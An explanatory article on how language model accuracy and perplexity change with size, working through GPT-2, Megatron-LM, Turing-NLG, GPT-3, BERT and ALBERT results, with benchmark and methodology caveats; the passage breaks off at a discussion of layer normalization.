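# Do larger language models keep getting more accurate? The evidence from GPT-2, BERT and their successors

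## What is being enlarged, what is being measured, and the argument at stake

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a passage with a gap, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. Most language models since 2018 have been transformers, a type of neural network, and their developers pretrain them on a very large body of unlabelled text before putting them to any particular use. Two early designs, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, became templates for many later models, and researchers soon built larger versions of both. In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) at the chip maker NVIDIA enlarged the GPT-2 design to 8.3 billion learned weights and the BERT design to 3.9 billion, and reported that accuracy rose with size in both.

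People have since drawn much broader conclusions from such results. If bigger models are more accurate and companies keep building bigger ones, it seems possible to forecast what AI systems will be able to do. That inference has several steps, and it relies on words such as "size", "loss" and "accuracy", which have exact meanings in the studies but are used more loosely elsewhere.

### Two kinds of pretrained transformer

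A transformer works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, and represents each token as a vector, or list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two sub-layers. The first, self-attention, updates the vector at each position with a weighted mix of the vectors at other positions, so the vector for "it" can include information from a noun several words away. The second, a feed-forward network, transforms each position separately. Each sub-layer adds its output to its input (the residual connection), and layer normalization rescales the numbers to keep them in a workable range. After the last layer, the network converts the final vectors into probabilities over the vocabulary. Pretraining repeats this over billions of tokens and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to make the correct tokens more probable.

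GPT-2 predicts the next token from the tokens to its left. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it in four sizes, from 117 million to 1,542 million parameters, on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Self-attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones. Every position therefore supplies a prediction to learn from, and the product of the predictions is the probability of the whole text:

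p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The same arrangement lets the model write: it picks a token, appends it, and predicts again.

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, wanted the model to predict each word from the words on both sides of it. They hid the words to be predicted because, if attention simply ran in both directions, the vectors of neighbouring words would carry information about the target word after the first layer, and a later layer could copy the answer instead of predicting it. BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to recover the originals. The procedure replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because the mask symbol never appears when people later use the model. In a second pretraining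 task, the model predicts whether one stretch of text followed another in the source.

Two-sided context helps a great deal with some tasks. When Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right version of their smaller model on the same text, it scored 77.8 at finding answers in a passage, against 87.9 for the masked version. But two-sided context leaves BERT with no natural way to write text. The two designs also differ in where they apply layer normalization, which turned out to matter for large BERT models. GPT-2 applies it at the input of each sub-layer ("pre"), while BERT applies it after the residual addition ("post").

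### Parameters, training tokens and compute

In these studies, "larger" nearly always means having more parameters, or learned weights. The parameter count, N, depends almost entirely on the number of layers and their width, H, which is the length of the vectors. A standard layer has about 4H² weights in self-attention and 8H² in the feed-forward network, or 12H² in total. The largest GPT-2-style model of Shoeybi and colleagues has 72 layers of width 3,072, so its layers contain about 12 × 72 × 3,072², or 8.15 billion, weights. The table that assigns a vector to each of 51,200 vocabulary entries adds 0.16 billion, which gives the 8.3 billion in the paper.

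Training tokens, D, are the tokens a model processes in pretraining, including repeats. The 8.3-billion-parameter model processed 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens at each of 300,000 steps, or about 157 billion tokens. One pass over the dataset took 68,507 steps, so the model went through the same text more than four times. BERT repeated its text even more. Devlin and colleagues report that it trained for a million steps of 128,000 tokens each, about 40 passes over a corpus of 3.3 billion words.

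Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common approximation for transformers that use all their weights on every token is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The 6 in the formula is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. The forward direction takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. For the NVIDIA model the formula gives 6 × 8.3 billion × 157 billion, or about 7.8 × 10²¹ operations. The hardware did somewhat more, roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations over nine days, based on the paper's top sustained speed of 15.1 quadrillion operations a second and 2.1 days for each pass over the data. Much of the gap comes from a memory-saving method that calculates the forward direction twice, and the formula also leaves out the part of attention that depends on the length of the text. The formula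 is still accurate enough to compare runs whose compute differs by factors of ten, which is mostly how people use it.

### Loss and perplexity

The pretraining loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens in the test text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and the loss for the next token is the negative log of the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

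Suppose the test text has four tokens and a model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8. The negative logs are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is 1.15. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here 3.16. A model that spread its probability evenly over a little more than three tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If a better model raises the third probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.80 and the perplexity to 2.24.

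Accuracy may not change in this example, because it measures only whether the model's most probable token is correct, and a wrong token could still have a probability of 0.5 in the third position.

Some recent publications call the loss "log-perplexity". *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed later model, which correspond to perplexities of 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. These values are low partly because the test text is computer code, much of which is easy to predict.

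A perplexity means little unless we know which text was used and what unit was counted. A tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) that makes smaller pieces produces more predictions per word, many of them easy, and so a lower perplexity per token. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that this would make Anthropic's models look better than they should in a naive comparison with OpenAI's. Researchers can correct for it by dividing each model's total loss by the same number of units. Shoeybi and colleagues did so on a standard test set that has 270,329 tokens under their tokenizer and 245,566 under the original one. Their published perplexity of 10.81 would have been about 8.7 without the correction.

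No such correction makes masked and left-to-right perplexities comparable. On held-out text, the largest BERT-style model of Shoeybi and colleagues reached a perplexity of 1.16 and their largest GPT-2-style model 9.27, but the two models were doing different tasks, so the first isn't eight times better. In the sentence "She poured the tea into a cup and added milk", a left-to-right model has to predict "tea" from "She poured the", which leaves dozens of reasonable nouns. A masked model can also use the later words, including "cup" and "milk". Multiplying the masked predictions together also doesn't give the probability of the text, since each prediction takes most of the other words as given. Comparing masked perplexities from different studies can mislead too. Devlin and colleagues reported 3.23 for their 340-million-parameter model, while Shoeybi and colleagues got 1.58 at practically the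 same size, with different training text and a different way of choosing what to mask.

### The tests

Researchers can test a pretrained model in two ways. In zero-shot testing, they give it the test text and record its predictions without training it on the task. In fine-tuned testing, they first train it further on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning adds very few weights. Sorting sentence pairs into three classes adds 3,072 to the larger BERT model's 340 million, although all the existing weights change too. The score then also depends on other factors, such as the number of labelled examples and the learning rate. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times and kept the run that scored best on the development set (labelled examples set aside for such choices). Shoeybi and colleagues tuned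 the settings for each model and task, then reported the median of five runs.

Researchers usually give GPT-2-style models two zero-shot tests:

- WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the score is perplexity, so there is no chance level in the usual sense.
- LAMBADA asks for the last word of a short passage, chosen so that people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. Blind guessing scores practically zero. Scoring rules matter here: Radford and colleagues raised the same model from 52.66% to 63.24% by filtering out words unlikely to end a sentence.

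For BERT-style models the usual tests involve fine-tuning:

- MNLI gives two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Chance is about 33%.
- QQP asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. A coin toss gets 50%, but most pairs are not duplicates, and always answering "no" gets about 63%.
- SQuAD 1.1 gives a question and a Wikipedia passage and asks for the stretch of the passage that answers it. The score is either the share of exact matches or F1, which gives credit for overlapping words. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, and on its development set a system that always declined to answer would be right about half the time.
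- RACE consists of reading-comprehension questions from English examinations for Chinese school pupils. Each has four options, so chance is 25%.

### The argument from size to capability

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes a current version of the forecasting argument. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as the training of a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, and considers progress at this the key to understanding advances in AI. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, while admitting to not knowing what they will be. That forecast starts from loss. A forecast that starts from the size of models needs four premises:

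1. Larger models reach lower loss.
2. Lower loss brings higher accuracy on tasks other than the pretraining one.
3. These relations continue beyond the sizes tested.
4. The resources for training larger models will keep growing.

The cleanest evidence on premise 1 comes from training several models on the same text, for the same number of tokens, with only the parameter count changing. A company's successive models can also differ in data and methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on one fixed dataset. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The chart plots log-perplexity against release date, so it cannot separate the effect of size from that of better data or methods. Raschka would like to see it plotted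 against training compute.

Testing premise 2 requires loss and accuracy from the same models. Devlin and colleagues report both for six BERT models, whose masked perplexity falls from 5.84 to 3.23 while MNLI accuracy rises from 77.9% to 86.6%. Another useful test is whether capability still changes when loss is held fixed. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models with downloadable weights and estimated that, at a given perplexity, their scores on an index of many benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes from OpenAI's chart that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar loss despite being almost three years apart. Developers now follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring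 model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. It therefore matters whether an accuracy figure was measured before or after reinforcement learning.

Premise 3 is about prediction, and the best test is a forecast that someone wrote down before training the larger model. The premise also covers two relations, size to loss and loss to accuracy, and the first could continue smoothly while the second departs from its earlier trend. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Both could be right, since a model's overall strength may be easier to forecast than a particular skill.

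Premise 4 concerns economics and engineering, so the relevant evidence is about budgets, chip production, electricity and the supply of text. By the formula above, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the compute if the number of training tokens stays the same, and a hundred times if the tokens also grow tenfold.

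## The GPT-2 studies: perplexity and accuracy from 117 million to 175 billion parameters

Between early 2019 and mid-2020, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft published scores for sixteen left-to-right models of the GPT-2 design, the largest with about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger models had lower loss in every series. They were also more accurate on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess a passage's last word, but on a few other tasks even the largest barely beat chance. The scores are now out of date. The best LAMBADA result rose from 68% to 86% within a few months of 2020, and today's leading models do so well on these tests that developers no longer use them to compare models.

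### OpenAI's four sizes

Radford and colleagues enlarged GPT-2 by making the network deeper and wider. For each size, they tuned the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) by hand to get the lowest perplexity on web text held out from training.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 12 | 768 | 37.50 | 45.99% |
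| 345 million | 24 | 1,024 | 26.37 | 55.48% |
| 762 million | 36 | 1,280 | 22.05 | 60.12% |
| 1,542 million | 48 | 1,600 | 17.48 | 63.24% |

OpenAI later corrected the three smaller parameter counts to 124, 355 and 774 million. The models themselves did not change, and the corrections are too small to affect any of the comparisons below.

The paper reports ten scores for each of four models. Scores improved in 29 of the 30 comparisons between one model and the next size up. The exception was a test in which the model chooses from ten words to fill in a missing noun in a passage from a children's book. Accuracy fell slightly between the two largest models, from 93.45% to 93.30%, but both were already close to a perfect score.

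On harder tasks, accuracy rose with model size but started near zero. When Radford and colleagues asked factual questions without supplying any source text, the largest model answered 4.1% correctly. The smallest did no better than the 1.0% scored by a program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question.

The results also suggested that still larger models would do better. All four models did about as well on held-out text as on their training text, and both scores improved as size increased. A model that had learned all it could from its data and begun to memorise it would show a widening gap between the two scores.

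### NVIDIA's three sizes

Shoeybi and colleagues trained each of their three models for 300,000 steps and 157 billion tokens, or 4.4 passes over 174 gigabytes of Wikipedia articles, news, stories and web pages.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| 2.5 billion | 54 | 1,920 | 12.76 | 61.73% |
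| 8.3 billion | 72 | 3,072 | 10.81 | 66.51% |

Since the training text and the number of tokens stayed the same, more data can't explain the larger models' better scores, but more compute could. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, the three runs took about 3.4 × 10²⁰, 2.4 × 10²¹ and 7.8 × 10²¹ operations, so the largest model, with 23 times the parameters of the smallest, also used 23 times the compute. The hardware records show nearly the same ratio. One pass over the data took 0.86 days on 64 processors for the smallest model and 2.10 days on 512 processors for the largest, or 55 and 1,075 processor-days.

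Either the 23-fold increase in parameters or the 23-fold increase in compute could therefore explain the 0.58 drop in WikiText-103 loss. To separate the two effects, Shoeybi and colleagues would have needed at least one more run. They could have trained the 355-million-parameter model on 23 times as many tokens, about 100 passes over their text, or stopped training the 8.3-billion-parameter model after some 12,800 steps, less than a fifth of one pass. Without that comparison, these results don't show how large a model to train on a fixed budget.

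Scores can also differ between models of the same size. NVIDIA's smallest model has the same shape as OpenAI's second-smallest, but its perplexity is 19.31 against 26.37, a bigger improvement than OpenAI got by going from 345 to 762 million parameters. The most likely reason is that Radford and colleagues removed every Wikipedia page from their training text, while Shoeybi and colleagues kept Wikipedia and removed only the articles in the WikiText-103 test set.

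On LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, the NVIDIA model scored 45.18% and OpenAI's scored 55.48%, but OpenAI's published series uses the filter for unlikely last words and NVIDIA used no filter. The filter added 10.6 points for the largest GPT-2 model. If it added about as much for the smaller one, the two labs' models were nearly equal. The NVIDIA paper also understates its own advance, because it compares its unfiltered 66.51% with OpenAI's filtered 63.24% instead of the unfiltered 52.66%.

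### The gain from each doubling

The three NVIDIA models are unevenly spaced, so comparing the raw gains between them would be misleading. A fairer measure is the gain per doubling of size. The number of doublings between two models is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their parameter counts:

doublings = log₂(N₂ / N₁)

LAMBADA accuracy rose by 16.55 points between 355 million and 2.5 billion parameters, or 5.9 points per doubling in model size over 2.82 doublings. Between 2.5 and 8.3 billion parameters, it rose by 4.78 points, or 2.8 per doubling over 1.73 doublings. The improvement in loss, the logarithm of perplexity, also slowed. Loss fell from 2.96 to 2.55 over the first range, or 0.15 per doubling, and then to 2.38 over the second, or 0.10 per doubling.

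Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* (2020) describes a model about twice the size of NVIDIA's, with 17 billion parameters in 78 layers. Microsoft trained it for the same number of steps as NVIDIA, with the same batch size and type of text, so that the results would be comparable. The model scored 67.98% on LAMBADA and reached a perplexity of 10.21 on WikiText-103, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Bigger is better*.

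| Step | Doublings | Fall in WikiText-103 loss per doubling | LAMBADA points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 117 to 345 million | 1.56 | 0.23 | 6.1 |
| OpenAI, 345 to 762 million | 1.14 | 0.16 | 4.1 |
| OpenAI, 762 to 1,542 million | 1.02 | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| NVIDIA, 355 million to 2.5 billion | 2.82 | 0.15 | 5.9 |
| NVIDIA, 2.5 to 8.3 billion | 1.73 | 0.10 | 2.8 |
| NVIDIA 8.3 billion to Microsoft 17 billion | 1.03 | 0.06 | 1.4 |

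The last row probably understates the effect of size a little, because the learning rate schedules differed. NVIDIA lowered the rate gradually to its minimum at the end of training. Microsoft spread the decline over 500,000 steps but stopped at 300,000, when the rate was still about a third of its peak. Loss usually drops a bit further as the rate comes down, so the 17-billion-parameter model might have scored better if the rate had finished falling.

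Every figure in the table is positive, so both measures improved monotonically, but monotonic improvements can be large or small. Suppose the gains on LAMBADA kept halving with each further doubling in size after Microsoft's model, to 0.7 points, then 0.35, and so on. Every larger model would beat the one before it, but none would pass 69.4%. It would be true that accuracy rises with every increase in size, as it would also be if accuracy went to 100%.

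The gains shrink even faster when measured per added parameter instead of per doubling. The first NVIDIA step added 2.1 billion parameters and raised accuracy by 16.6 points. The second added 5.8 billion and raised it by 4.8 points, and the step to Microsoft's model added 8.7 billion and raised it by 1.5.

Part of the slowdown on LAMBADA occurs because a model that is right 62% of the time has fewer mistakes left to correct than one that is right 45% of the time. But each doubling in size also removed a smaller share of the remaining errors, about 12% on the first NVIDIA step, 7% on the second and 4% on the step to 17 billion parameters, so having fewer errors left isn't the whole explanation. The amount of training data may also have contributed, because all four models trained on 157 billion tokens, which left the largest with about 9 tokens per parameter and the smallest with about 440.

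OpenAI's loss figures don't fit the pattern of shrinking gains as neatly. Loss fell by the same amount per doubling of model size in the first and last size increases, but by less in between. Radford and colleagues didn't report how many training steps each model took, so we can't check whether the largest trained for longer. Gains in LAMBADA accuracy did shrink, from 6.1 points per doubling to 3.1.

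### Repeat runs and shared text

NVIDIA's series has three model sizes, each trained once. Measuring how much of a score is luck would require several runs from different random starting weights, but nine days on 512 processors was too much computing to repeat for that purpose. Three points are also too few to establish the shape of a curve, because a formula with three adjustable constants can usually pass through all of them, leaving no data to test it on.

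Slides from March 2020 by Shoeybi and colleagues give some indirect evidence of how uncertain these scores are. They list slightly different LAMBADA scores for the same models, with 46.26% for the smallest, about a point above the paper's figure, and 61.52% for the middle one. With these numbers the gains per doubling become 5.4 and 2.9 points, so they still shrink with size. LAMBADA's limited number of passages adds sampling error, but this is small next to a rise of 16 points. The slides also include a separate family of conversation models, trained on Reddit discussions at five sizes from 117 million to 8.3 billion parameters. Their perplexity fell with each increase in size, from 23.14 to 13.24, which makes it hard to attribute the NVIDIA loss trend to luck.

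Another worry is that the training data may have contained some of the test text. To check, Radford and colleagues searched an index of the training text for every run of eight consecutive words in a test set, ignoring capitals and punctuation. They found matches for 2.42% of the runs in WikiText-103 and 1.2% on average in LAMBADA. With a similar check, Shoeybi and colleagues found at most 10.8% in WikiText-103 and 1.4% in LAMBADA.

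An overlap of 10.8% is about what we would expect from a model trained on Wikipedia, since the WikiText-103 test set shares 9.09% of its eight-word runs with its own training set. Many such runs are stock phrases, and editors reuse whole paragraphs across related Wikipedia articles. LAMBADA matters more here because its overlap is so low. NVIDIA had left a large collection of books out of the training text because it overlaps with LAMBADA.

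All three NVIDIA models trained on the same text, so overlap with the test data would distort the effect of size only if it helped the larger models more than the smaller ones. That is possible, because a larger network can memorise more and could benefit more from the same leaked passage. The best available evidence comes from the largest GPT-2 model, whose LAMBADA accuracy went from 63.2% to 62.9% when Radford and colleagues dropped every example with any overlap. Even if this 0.3-point effect was several times larger at 8.3 billion parameters, it can't explain much of a 21-point rise. There is no equivalent recalculation for WikiText-103, so the perplexity trend is somewhat less secure in this respect.

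### GPT-3's eight sizes

OpenAI's next series is much more informative because it has eight sizes and a far wider range. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained models from 125 million parameters to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. The design is nearly the same as GPT-2's. The main change is that in alternating layers each position draws on only some earlier positions, mostly nearby ones. Every model processed 300 billion tokens, so compute again rose in step with size, this time by a factor of 1,400.

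Brown and colleagues at OpenAI lowered the learning rate as the models grew, from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00006 for the largest. NVIDIA used the same peak rate, 0.00015, for all three of its models, which may have been too low for the smallest. That rate is close to the 0.00016 that OpenAI used for a model of 2.7 billion parameters, but half of what it used for one of 350 million with the same batch size as NVIDIA's. If NVIDIA's smallest model did learn too slowly, the gain of 5.9 points per doubling on the first step is too high, and the slowdown afterwards looks sharper than it should.

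Brown and colleagues tested the models without fine-tuning. Besides zero-shot tests they used few-shot ones, in which the prompt contains a number of solved examples, typically 10 to 100, and the weights stay as they are. The full results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* cover dozens of tasks. A selection shows how differently they responded to size (accuracy in per cent):

| Parameters | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot | TriviaQA, zero-shot | Two-digit addition, few-shot | RACE (high school), few-shot | WiC, few-shot | ANLI round 3, few-shot |
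|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 42.7 | 22.0 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 34.3 | 49.8 | 35.0 |
| 350M | 54.3 | 40.4 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 37.0 | 55.0 | 34.4 |
| 760M | 60.4 | 63.2 | 14.0 | 3.5 | 40.4 | 53.0 | 35.1 |
| 1.3B | 63.6 | 57.0 | 19.7 | 4.5 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| 2.7B | 67.1 | 78.1 | 31.3 | 8.9 | 42.3 | 51.6 | 32.7 |
| 6.7B | 70.3 | 79.1 | 38.7 | 11.9 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 33.9 |
| 13B | 72.5 | 81.3 | 41.8 | 55.5 | 45.1 | 51.1 | 34.5 |
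| 175B | 76.2 | 86.4 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 40.2 |
| Best earlier result | 68.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | – | 90.0 | 76.1 | 48.3 |

Brown and colleagues did not report a WikiText-103 score for GPT-3 because its training data contains Wikipedia. They instead used a collection of text that predates the modern internet, on which the largest model reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with 35.8 for GPT-2. On their own held-out text, loss followed a power law in compute with only slight deviations. This means each doubling of compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, slightly below one, so the absolute improvement shrinks each time even while the trend holds.

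Researchers cited the LAMBADA scores in a dispute over whether enlarging models was still worthwhile. Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues had concluded from the 1.5-point difference between NVIDIA's model and Microsoft's that further expansion of hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues disagreed and pointed to GPT-3's zero-shot score of 76%, 8 points above Microsoft's.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because most of the 8 points didn't come from size. OpenAI's own 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 70.3%, beating Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model with about three quarters of the compute, by the 6ND formula. Most of the gain came from the training text, the number of tokens, the learning rates, or some combination of these. The text included two collections of books, and Brown and colleagues found that it contained a significant minority of LAMBADA, partly because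 of a bug in their filter, though they judged the effect on the score negligible. Within the GPT-3 series, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters added 3.7 points over 3.75 doublings, or about one point per doubling. So Bisk and colleagues were right that returns were diminishing on zero-shot LAMBADA.

They were wrong to take LAMBADA as a guide to everything else. The same increase from 13 to 175 billion parameters raised zero-shot accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 41.8% to 64.3%. That is 6 points per doubling in size, up from 2.3 between the two smallest models. Few-shot accuracy at adding two-digit numbers was below 9% for the five smallest models, then 11.9%, 55.5% and 100% for the three largest.

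Even on a single test, the measured effect of size depends on the prompt format. A LAMBADA passage doesn't indicate that the next word must be the last word of the sentence, and many "wrong" answers are reasonable continuations. In the few-shot version, each passage has a blank at the end, and the solved examples show that one word fills it. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 42.7% zero-shot to 22.0% few-shot, while the largest model gained 10 points. The rise from smallest to largest is therefore 34 points zero-shot and 64 points few-shot. Few-shot accuracy also fell from 63.2% at 760 million parameters to 57.0% at 1.3 billion, a drop that doesn't appear in the zero-shot results.

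Accuracy sometimes fell with size on other tasks too. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, zero-shot accuracy fell from 66.2% at 13 billion parameters to 60.5% at 175 billion, although few-shot accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.5%. Brown and colleagues describe scaling as relatively smooth for most tasks, and their average over 42 benchmarks rises steadily, but they caution against treating that average as a rigorous measure.

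### Where size hardly helped

In WiC, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so random guessing gets 50%. Few-shot accuracy ranged from 49.8% to 55.3% across the eight model sizes with no clear trend, and GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the official test set. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings of the task, and none worked well. A fine-tuned BERT model with about 340 million parameters scored 69.6%.

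ANLI uses the same three possible relations between two sentences as MNLI, but consists of examples that existing models got wrong. Chance is about 33%, and every model below 175 billion parameters scored close to that in all three rounds. GPT-3 reached 40.2% in the third round, almost halfway from chance to the best fine-tuned score of 48.3%. Brown and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.2 points for this test, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. In the second round, GPT-3 still scored only 34.0%.

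Both tasks require comparing two pieces of text, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the models were generally weak at this. The models may have lacked the ability, or they may have had some of it that the prompt failed to bring out. The zero-shot WiC results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because all eight models scored exactly 0.00%, when blind guessing would have scored 50%. Such a result must come from the way the test was set up, so flat accuracy across model sizes does not always show a limit on what larger models can learn.

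Size did help on RACE, a collection of English examination questions. Few-shot accuracy on the high-school questions, where chance is 25%, rose at each of the seven steps in model size, from 34.3% to 46.8%. The average gain was 1.2 points per doubling. At that rate, GPT-3 would have needed about 36 more doublings to match the best fine-tuned result of the time, 90.0%. Shoeybi and colleagues achieved that result by combining five fine-tuned BERT-style models of 3.9 billion parameters each.

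## The BERT studies: larger models that got worse, and the change that made them better

Loss fell as the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models grew, but enlarging BERT did not always improve it. In 2019, researchers at Google enlarged BERT from 334 million to 1.27 billion parameters, and the larger model scored worse on every test they reported. NVIDIA then trained a BERT-style model of the same shape, and it beat NVIDIA's own smaller model on every test. NVIDIA credited a change in the order of operations inside each layer, but the two teams' training also differed in several other ways.

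### Gains up to 340 million parameters

Devlin and colleagues trained six BERT models that differed in depth (the number of layers), width and number of attention heads (parallel copies of self-attention, each working on its own slice of the vectors). They kept the rest of the training the same and averaged each accuracy over five fine-tuning runs.

| Layers | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
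| Width | 768 | 768 | 768 | 768 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Heads | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Masked perplexity | 5.84 | 5.24 | 4.68 | 3.99 | 3.54 | 3.23 |
| MNLI | 77.9% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 86.6% |
| MRPC | 79.8% | 82.2% | 84.8% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 87.8% |
| SST-2 | 88.4% | 90.7% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 93.3% | 93.7% |

All four measures improve at every step. The improvement on MRPC, a test of recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing, is surprising because the task has only 3,600 labelled training examples. A network with 340 million weights might be expected to memorise so few examples and learn nothing general from them. Devlin and colleagues suggested that large models do well here because fine-tuning adds so few new weights, so the models can use what they learned in pretraining even when the dataset is tiny.

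Not all of the improvement comes from size, though. The two six-layer models have the same number of parameters, because extra heads only split the same vectors into smaller pieces. Yet the model with 12 heads scored 1.3 points higher on MNLI and 2.6 points higher on MRPC than the one with 3.

The series ended at a width of 1,024, so it left open what a wider model would do.

### A BERT four times larger, and worse

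Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, kept the 24 layers of the 334-million-parameter BERT-large and doubled the width to 2,048. A layer of width H has about 12H² weights, so this roughly quadrupled the parameter count, to 1.27 billion. They trained this model, BERT-xlarge, for 125,000 steps on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia, the same settings they used for their own copy of BERT-large. The table also includes two of their ALBERT models.

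| | BERT-large | BERT-xlarge | ALBERT-xlarge | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 334 million | 1,270 million | 60 million | 235 million |
| Layers, width | 24, 1,024 | 24, 2,048 | 24, 2,048 | 12, 4,096 |
| Training speed (BERT-xlarge = 1) | 3.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 92.4 | 86.3 | 93.0 | 94.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 83.9 | 73.8 | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| MNLI | 85.8% | 80.5% | 85.4% | 88.0% |
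| SST-2 | 92.2% | 87.8% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| RACE | 73.8% | 39.7% | 73.9% | 82.3% |

The size of the fall on RACE is uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Lan and colleagues give 73.9% for BERT-large and 54.3%, rather than 39.7%, for BERT-xlarge, without explaining the discrepancy. A later version of the paper omits BERT-xlarge. But even the smaller fall is almost 20 points, and scores on the other four tests also fell.

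BERT-xlarge was worse at guessing masked words, the task it had trained on. Lan and colleagues saw no obvious sign of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text, though that is what people usually suspect when a bigger network does worse.

A lack of capacity can't explain the larger network's result either, because a network twice as wide can reproduce the narrower one exactly. The copy repeats every number in the vectors, duplicates the attention heads and the units of the feed-forward networks, and halves the weights that read the duplicated numbers. The mean and standard deviation of each vector stay the same, so layer normalization has the same effect. Some setting of BERT-xlarge's weights therefore matches BERT-large, but training failed to find it or anything better. The result was a failure of optimization, the process of adjusting the weights, and it doesn't show how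 well a model of that size could do.

### ALBERT: one set of weights for every layer

Lan and colleagues responded by cutting the number of weights. ALBERT uses the same set of weights at every layer, so 24 layers need no more weights than one. ALBERT also shrinks the vocabulary table. At a width of 4,096, a table for 30,000 tokens would normally contain 123 million weights. ALBERT instead gives each token a vector of 128 numbers and converts it to full width with a matrix shared by all tokens. The table and matrix together contain 4.4 million weights.

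ALBERT-xlarge has the same depth and width as the failed BERT-xlarge, and it scored 73.9% on RACE. A model with a width of 2,048 could therefore train successfully with the same optimizer and learning rate if its layers shared their weights.

ALBERT-xxlarge beat BERT-large on all five tests with 30% fewer parameters, but it is smaller only in storage, so the result is weak evidence against the value of size. Each token passes through 12 layers of about 201 million weights each, so the model does as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 2.4 billion parameters, about eight times as much as BERT-large. Training was only about three times slower, probably because wide matrices use the hardware more efficiently and the chips have fewer weights to synchronise. Lan and colleagues also compared the two models after similar training times, 34 hours for BERT-large and 32 for ALBERT-xxlarge.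 BERT-large improved to 77.3% on RACE, still behind ALBERT-xxlarge's 82.5%.

Sharing weights lowered the average score over the five tests from 82.3 to 79.8 in a 12-layer model of width 768. It also only delayed the point at which larger models got worse. In three-layer ALBERT models, RACE accuracy rose from 54.0% at a width of 1,024 to 58.2% at 2,048 and 60.4% at 4,096, but fell to 56.0% at 6,144. Going from 24 layers to 48 at a width of 1,024 lowered accuracy from 68.7% to 66.9%. Lan and colleagues saw no overfitting in the three-layer models either.

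### Two places for layer normalization

Shoeybi and colleagues kept separate weights for every layer and changed where the normalization happens. Layer normalization takes a vector v, subtracts its mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

LN(v) = γ × (v − μ) / σ + β

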